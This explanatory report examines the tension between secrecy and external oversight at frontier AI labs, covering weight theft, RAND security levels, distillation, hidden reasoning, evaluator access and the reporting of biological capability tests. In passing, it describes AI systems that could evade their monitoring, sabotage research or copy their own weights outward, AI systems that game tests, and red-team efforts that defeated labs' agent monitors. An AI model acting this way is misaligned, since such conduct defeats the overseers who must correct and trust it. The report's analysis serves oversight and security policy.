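# Secrecy and external oversight at frontier AI companies

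## Who keeps what secret at AI companies, and who checks them

Frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. They offer many of their models to the public and publish a fair amount about them, usually in a "system card", a document released with a new model that summarises its safety tests. They also keep a great deal secret. Thieves, hostile states and would-be attackers could use some of this information to do harm. Regulators, researchers and journalists would need some of it to check whether the models behave as the companies intend and whether the companies keep their promises. Often both groups would want the same information, so secrecy conflicts with external oversight, the checking of a company by people it does not employ.

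### What the companies hold

Companies guard the weights of their best models most closely. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights; they send text to the company's computers and get text back. Training methods, which matter almost as much, include the data, the algorithms and the many small tricks a company uses to turn computing power into a capable model. A rival who learned them could skip much of the trial and error.

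Each company also has unreleased models and the results of tests it runs on all its models. Some tests measure dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with a biological weapon. Others check for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company also has logs of what models did at work, which often include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Outsiders rarely see the company's security arrangements or its internal decision-making, including who approved a release, which warnings staff raised, and when someone waived a rule.

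### Four reasons for withholding

The most obvious reason for secrecy is the risk of theft, since a description of how a company protects its weights would help anyone planning to steal them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, so a state that cannot easily buy the necessary chips may prefer to steal a finished model than to build one. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models.

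Companies also withhold information that could help people use a model to do serious harm. A detailed account of what a model got right on a weapons question may reveal useful information about weapons, and a precise description of a filter may help someone get around it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigates their risks, compares the problem to software security, where researchers who responsibly disclose a new flaw do not announce it as soon as they find it.

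A less familiar reason for holding back a finding is that it could help other developers build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control it. Anthropic gave this reason in the autumn of 2026, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

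Lastly, disclosure can lose a company money or damage its reputation. Competitors can learn a company's plans and spending from its release dates and computing budgets. Companies also call their training datasets commercially sensitive, but Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* the allegation that disclosing them would also reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

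Of the arguments for secrecy, only those about theft, misuse and acceleration are claims about public safety. Sixteen companies distinguished safety from commercial reasons when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They pledged public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Belfield reads the text as requiring a company to weigh how sensitive a commercial secret is against what society would gain from seeing it. The signatories also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details they could not publish.

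In practice, companies' reasons for secrecy are mixed. A method that would speed up every rival also gives its owner a valuable lead, and Delaney and Acharya describe the incentive to protect that lead without any appeal to safety. When a company redacts a document before publishing it, readers usually cannot tell which motive was decisive. Companies also want to protect their reputations. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, expect companies to be reluctant to share test results that point to weak safeguards, which are the results an overseer most needs. But they also say that pressure to publish might make companies examine themselves less closely, to avoid finding anything unfavourable to report. If so, some confidentiality would serve safety even where the company's motive is to avoid embarrassment.

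The safety argument for secrecy is that sharing some information is dangerous, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could do harm or enable someone to do it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. So can a general idea, because a capable developer may be able to fill in the details, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. Drawing attention to a published fact can add to the danger by showing an attacker where to look.

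Bostrom raises a concern similar to the acceleration worry in his discussion of military research. A country far ahead of its enemies may gain little from extending its lead if its discoveries leak, since both sides then develop more destructive weapons sooner.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad and covers harm to anyone. He includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property, and even the risk to a criminal that the police might learn where he is. By the same logic, an embarrassing safety test result is a hazard to the company that ran the test. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not show that the public is better off without it. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how such harms compare with the benefits of information, and that comparison has to be made separately for each piece of information.

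### What a released product does not show

An outsider who wants to judge whether a company's models are misaligned needs to know what the models can do, how they have behaved, what freedom they have inside the company and what would stop them if they misbehaved. Charnock and colleagues picked out four disclosures that they thought would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to companies:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and what it plans to do on seeing them
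- how the abilities of internally used models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Published test scores are a poor substitute for the evidence behind a company's safety conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests companies report. While the science is this immature, outsiders need to see a company's evidence as well as its conclusion.

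Judging a company's conduct requires information that customers can't get by using its product. In 2026, for example, US Representative Greg Casar pressed Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, what instructions the models had received, and what their reasoning showed.

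A customer would not have noticed a lapse that Anthropic disclosed that August, either. In May 2025 the company had introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations between the models and the company's contractors for the next eleven months. The public knows of this lapse and others because Anthropic chose to disclose them in the same document. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several of the others, including a case in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

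The larger gap concerns models that the public cannot use. According to Delaney and Acharya, companies keep every major model internal for months before release, and they never release some. In its August report, Anthropic mentioned one it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its top model at the time. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory models. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

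By November 2026, the gap between unreleased and public models had grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also found that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models permanently in-house. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also prevent outsiders from testing the models.

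An unreleased model can still do harm. METR's 2025 essay gives three ways:

- **Theft.** Someone may steal the weights, and this danger lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody is using the model.
- **Misuse by insiders.** Employees may turn a very capable system to their own ends.
- **Misalignment.** The model may pursue unintended aims while at work inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

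Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model doing AI research could corrupt the training data of its successors. Testing a model just before its public release is too late to prevent most of these harms. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, so the danger already extends beyond the companies themselves. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

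In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the evaluation group Apollo Research suggested that companies could also run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but acknowledged that this was speculation because outsiders had no view of those systems. Public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems in released products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies no equivalent pressure on internal use, although companies' choices about internal use shape the systems they later release to the public.

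### Who checks, and who may see what

Much of the checking starts from what companies publish about themselves, and in 2025 they sometimes published late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework."

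Outside evaluators have since gained more access. METR's list of its own work for 2026 includes tests of new models before release, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (a company's written arguments about how dangerous its models are), and three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the participation of all four companies. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI using versions unavailable to the public. Legislators also send companies letters, and journalists find sources, but companies may answer only part of a letter, and evaluators often work on terms agreed with the company. In its November assessment,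 METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

Such terms make sense because the danger of a disclosure depends on who receives it:

- **The public.** Publication reaches everyone, thieves and rivals included. Charnock and colleagues would add misaligned models, which could use a description of their own monitoring to evade it.
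- **A government.** Officials can keep a secret and act on what they learn. A company may fear them for that reason, since confidentiality spares it bad publicity but not a regulator's disapproval.
- **A vetted outsider.** An evaluator or auditor bound to confidentiality can study material that would be unsafe to publish, with access that varies a good deal from one arrangement to another.
- **Rival companies.** News that a competitor has moved more computing power into automated research could push them to do the same. Private exchanges between competitors can also raise problems under competition law, and Belfield suggests routing them through a third party or a government.

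Details of a company's security can be safe to share with a government but unsafe to publish. A full account of the locks, staff vetting and network defences around a model's weights would help thieves if it were public, but it would also help a government agency find weak points and offer support. Belfield proposes that the company state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details to its home government. This tells thieves little, but the public has to trust that someone competent has read the details and would object if the security were poor.

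What is at stake when a company or government withholds information depends on what it withheld, why, and what outsiders can no longer check as a result. Most of the strongest evidence for METR's November assessment was withheld to avoid accelerating rivals. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they would have reached the same view had they seen what METR saw. This is a real loss because METR found that much of the withheld evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

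## Protecting model weights and hidden reasoning from theft and copying

The risk of theft is a strong argument for secrecy, most clearly for a model's weights, because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), a US research organisation with long ties to national security work, puts the cost of the necessary computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training begins, but might be able to infer it from the weights. A company can't undo a leak, and RAND noted that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently by 2024. Many defences against theft don't hinder overseers, but some also limit what outsiders can learn about a company's conduct.

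### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier companies and government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in, and asked how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level describes a system that should stop one of those classes. A defence first appears at the lowest level where the attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

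| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central control of all copies, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
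| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 is meant to defend against attackers who can mount a serious operation more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 against the few operations that a leading state prioritises. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of a standard for AI data centres, is an attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements.

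The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels, which are therefore a rough guide. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND also had oversight in mind. It accepted that companies cannot responsibly share everything about their defences, but it did not want security teams to decide in private what was adequate when the public would bear the consequences. A common scale would give a precise meaning to the kind of public security statement that Belfield proposes.

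### What the companies have reached

Public claims about security levels are few and modest. Delaney and Acharya found one in the model card (a document much like a system card) for Google's Gemini 2.5, which in 2025 described the model as "aligned with RAND SL2". On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. If the reported ratings are right, either company could probably keep out most criminals but not a skilled team working for a government.

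Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems when it carried them out. That is a reasonable objection to the method. But the company's risk report in August had described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of undiscovered software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that bar. Since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, a rating at or slightly below SL3 fits what Anthropic has said about itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also puts security first among the areas it must "quickly and dramatically improve".

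Outsiders have trouble learning more than this. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies' security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. Keeping the level itself secret seems to protect little. Anthropic has already said publicly that its safeguards do not cover the best attacks by hostile intelligence services. Those services would learn little more from a rating by a reviewer with proper access, and the public would have better evidence than two anonymous sources.

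Cost and competition explain part of the shortfall. Delaney and Acharya argue that SL5 would be too expensive for any one company, and that isolated networks would slow its research while less careful rivals moved ahead. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

Incidents in 2026 showed that attackers did not need a state's resources to break into frontier AI companies. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). In October, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* described how AI agents from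 Cathedral, a security startup, reached salary records and internal messages at Anthropic in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed any weights, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

People with legitimate access are also a danger. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) covers the October arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

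Nobody has publicly shown that a state stole weights in any of these episodes. That is weak reassurance, because RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of its interviewees said the great majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Which defences hide something from an overseer

Many of RAND's measures protect the weights without limiting what anyone knows about the model. A company can keep fewer copies and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It can run the model on confidential computing hardware, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, and it can limit how fast data leaves the storage system. Engineers can still question the model under these measures, safety staff can write up what it did, and an evaluator can read what they wrote. From SL2 upwards, RAND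 also asks companies to log every sensitive interaction with the weights, and those logs could show an investigator who had used a model before an incident.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A cut would affect relatively few overseers, because studying a model's behaviour rarely requires reading the weights themselves. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings are an exception. RAND expects restricted interfaces to ease the conflict between security and productive work, and these might also serve some of those researchers.

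Other measures do limit who knows what. RAND's SL3 includes an insider-threat programme, and its SL4 adds integrity tests for employees, restrictions on sensitive details of the security system, and a policy of putting leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals. RAND intends these measures to prevent model theft, but a programme that watches for employees copying files could also catch one who sends a safety complaint to a journalist, and a company embarrassed by the complaint may treat both as leaks. An overseer would want to know which actions the company counts as insider threats.

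### Two terabytes and a hundred pages

A large model's weights can take up about ten million times as much storage as a 100-page report. A trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's estimate that frontier models run to terabytes. The report, at 2,000 characters per page, takes up about 200 kilobytes.

If a company limited traffic out of its weight storage to one megabyte per second, copying the whole model would take 23 days of uninterrupted transfer, while copying the report would take a fifth of a second. A thief could compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, but even at half a byte per weight the transfer would take almost six days, giving security staff time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them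 ineffective and very disruptive.

A company can lock down its weights and still report on its conduct. A document stating when an incident happened, what instructions the model had and who approved the model's release contains none of the weights, and the company can publish it without loosening any limit on outgoing data. A company that cites weight theft as its reason for withholding such facts therefore needs a more specific argument, for instance that a passage reveals how to get past its security measures.

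A data-transfer limit that would hold back model weights for weeks would let a training method through at once, because the method may fit on a few pages. In its 2024 report, RAND noted that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to techniques and design know-how, and finds that some insights could pass to an outsider in a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glance at a screen.

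The main defence proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Formal classification begins at the third of their five levels. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. They acknowledge that these measures would substantially restrict ordinary research. Compartmentalisation would also make internal warnings harder to piece together, since an employee confined to one project may never learn that colleagues on another have seen the same problem. They leave companies to decide which insights justify these measures, which is a separate question from whether a method is dangerous to publish.

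### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing anything from a data centre. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. RAND included distillation among its 38 attack methods in 2024. At the time, experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

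NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that these companies broke the American firms' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions, partly by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". The companies also spread their requests over many providers and switched routes when one was blocked. Spreading requests this way weakens one of RAND's SL3 measures, a limit on how much any single set of credentials can draw from a model.

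Limits on outgoing data do not help much either. A billion tokens of English text is about 4 or 5 gigabytes, several hundred times smaller than the 2-terabyte model, and it is sent as ordinary answers to what look like legitimate customers.

The advisory is hard for an outsider to check. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Later versions of the DeepSeek models may explain the discrepancy, but a reader would need the account records behind the accusation to be sure.

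A model's chain of thought is especially valuable to a copier because a new model can learn to imitate the intermediate steps of solving a hard problem as well as the final answer. The agencies list extracting chains of thought among the advanced tactics, and say that MiniMax used reasoning from Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model. Companies therefore have a reason to hide the raw reasoning from customers.

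When companies hide a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose important evidence. If a model cheats on a task, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the instructions or knowingly tried to get around them. It may also show that the model suspected it was being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests. Chains of thought are an imperfect record of why a model acted, but without them researchers have only its behaviour to interpret. Representative Casar's office faced this problem when it asked what the models' reasoning had shown in Anthropic's three security incidents.

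One recommended defence could also affect researchers who never ask for hidden reasoning. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. An independent researcher running a large automated test might fit that description. If a company altered the answers without saying so, the researcher could publish results about a model that no ordinary customer uses. Companies could reduce this risk by registering researchers in advance, but researchers would then have to tell the company they were testing its model.

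### What it costs to let an evaluator in

Evaluators with confidential access through a company's interface can study a model closely without creating another copy of its weights for thieves to target. METR (2026), in an account of its own security, says it handles both outputs that include hidden chains of thought and the access keys needed to obtain them. It classes both as sensitive, along with material from unreleased models, and has a more restricted category for architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. None of its categories includes model weights. But an evaluator with this kind of access may well learn sensitive information that would fit on a few pages and be easy to copy.

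METR therefore has to keep secrets too, and sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions, and METR warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, since a series of such denials would reveal what it does have.

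These rules also limit what the public hears from some of the best-informed people outside the companies. METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on a developer. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company is close to a given capability. The restriction makes sense because such a remark could reveal what METR has seen in confidence. But it also makes readers depend heavily on METR's official reports and on the terms under which it can publish them.

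The precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. In March a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use a lot of computing and the developer had provided the credits for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

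The second incident came closer to exposing the companies' secrets. In May, hackers who appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials. At the time, METR's public viewer for test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished data, and someone had accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in the database behind it. An independent researcher reported the bug. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or read anything confidential. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring.

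Each added evaluator is another place secrets can leak from, and one that works with several companies may hold secrets from all of them. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four participating companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But companies and governments already give sensitive access to people who do no evaluation. In July 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic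 cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

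## Publishing the results of biological and nuclear capability tests

Frontier AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and they publish some of the results. Some of the evidence behind those results could help an attacker, but much of it would not.

### What a test result contains

A full account of a test would include six kinds of information.

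| Part of the result | What it tells a reader | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Whether the model did better than earlier ones | Little, except which model to try |
| Comparison with human experts | Whether the score is high | Little, as with the score |
| Method | How hard the test was, and whether testers got the model's best work | Usually little, but tricks for getting past a model's refusals are useful |
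| Questions | What skill the test measures | Sometimes a hint about which step or pathogen matters |
| The model's answers | Whether the graders judged them correctly | Possibly working instructions |
| Threat pathway | Which attacker the company has in mind, and what obstacle the model might remove | Little in outline, more if it details each step |

A test score means very little on its own. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the comparison favours the model on one of the six, a virology test, because the experts took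 a harder version. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about the level of an expert.

The way a test is scored can affect whether its results show a difference between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models have to find faults in laboratory procedures. The models had to choose a single correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, required them to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1, and readers could learn this without seeing any of the test's virology content.

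Test questions and answers are harder to publish safely, but if none are published, readers may know only a test's title. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. They thought that publishing one example, with the dangerous details removed, would often be enough to show what a test measures.

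### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how well it performed, how it compared with people, and what the company concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the criterion in full.

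Some of the criteria concern the company's reasoning. It should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one worked example, a score below 60%, the level of a novice with some science education, would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only be a reason for more testing. The company should also report what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

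STREAM offers two ways to handle sensitive items. A company may black out parts of a sample question and answer. STREAM's example hides the pathogen, the trait to be enhanced and every step of the procedure, but still shows that the question requires a detailed protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test. Alternatively, the company can give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them, in which case it loses no marks for leaving them out. This works only if the body is competent to judge the material and its statement is specific enough to be useful.

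McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a high mark does not mean that the model is safe, and a candid account of a badly flawed test could earn full marks. The first version also leaves out two important kinds of study: red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all written before the standard existed, and found that companies could learn a good deal from one another. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Those seven included giving sample questions, describing in full how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and saying what results would have overturned the conclusion.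 Reed and colleagues suggested that companies might leave out details of their testing methods because these could help attackers or were commercially valuable.

### Two system cards from late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 does well on several of these points. It defines two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 might have reached the lower level, and the company applied the corresponding protections. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher level.

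Anthropic also publishes scores, thresholds and human comparisons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic disclosed that some scores came from an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered them. It also warned that another test, on evading DNA suppliers' checks, might be a poor guide to whether the designs would work.

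The account of these tests still has gaps under STREAM's rules. It contains no sample question or answer, not even a redacted one. It also refers readers to earlier system cards for details, but only information in the document itself counts under STREAM. An independent review of Anthropic's unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risk could have made up for some of these omissions, but Anthropic did not disclose one.

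The finding about the higher level depended heavily on the kind of expert judgement that STREAM does not yet cover. Reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them. Two chemistry experts thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, which indicated that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world leader in the field. Publishing the disagreement showed readers how much the conclusion depended on a few people, without disclosing any chemistry.

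Anthropic was able to publish more detail about an exercise with a harmless goal. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the others, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic reported that the model had failed to mention a trade-off between resistance genes. Describing a comparable mistake in a weapons plan could help someone correct it. Exercises like this therefore let outsiders see more of the evidence, although skill at defending crops is an imperfect measure of skill at building weapons.

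In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model fell short of the higher level. None of the teams' reports in its new exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

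Anthropic could answer him without disclosing anything about biology. The best reason not to is that no single score captures the risk, and a rigid rule might be worse than an informed judgement. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, and remain free to revise it. Governments could use such a list too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that officials may have to improvise if a model acquires dangerous biological abilities, as they did earlier in 2026 when they reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from one of its models.

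### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the papers that autumn and in December recommended publishing them without the details that would let others make such a virus. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, but it feared a bioterror attack. It also worried that publication would lead more laboratories to do such work and make an accidental release more likely, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

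The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the scientists revised their papers and presented more data. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted, 12 to 6, to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. If the United States withheld information that other countries might need, it could also damage the cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

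The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon. All 18 voting members had the full manuscript and could question its author, so their disagreement suggests that access to the evidence will not always settle whether publication is dangerous. The public had less evidence, since the board had also considered unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified briefing.

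The board's general rule was to publish unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant, near-term risk, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. Applied to an AI test, the rule would favour publishing the score and the comparison with humans, but might justify withholding some of the answers. Neither publishing nor withholding everything suited the H5N1 papers, because they contained details that some health officials might need and other people might misuse. Both the majority and the dissenters called for a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them.

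### Managed access to the protein study

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 used such an arrangement. It examined the software that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. Two years earlier, Microsoft researchers had discovered that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins in ways that might get past this software. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the study, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches. One program had missed more than 75% of the potentially toxic designs. The researchers kept the weakness secret until the software had been upgraded.

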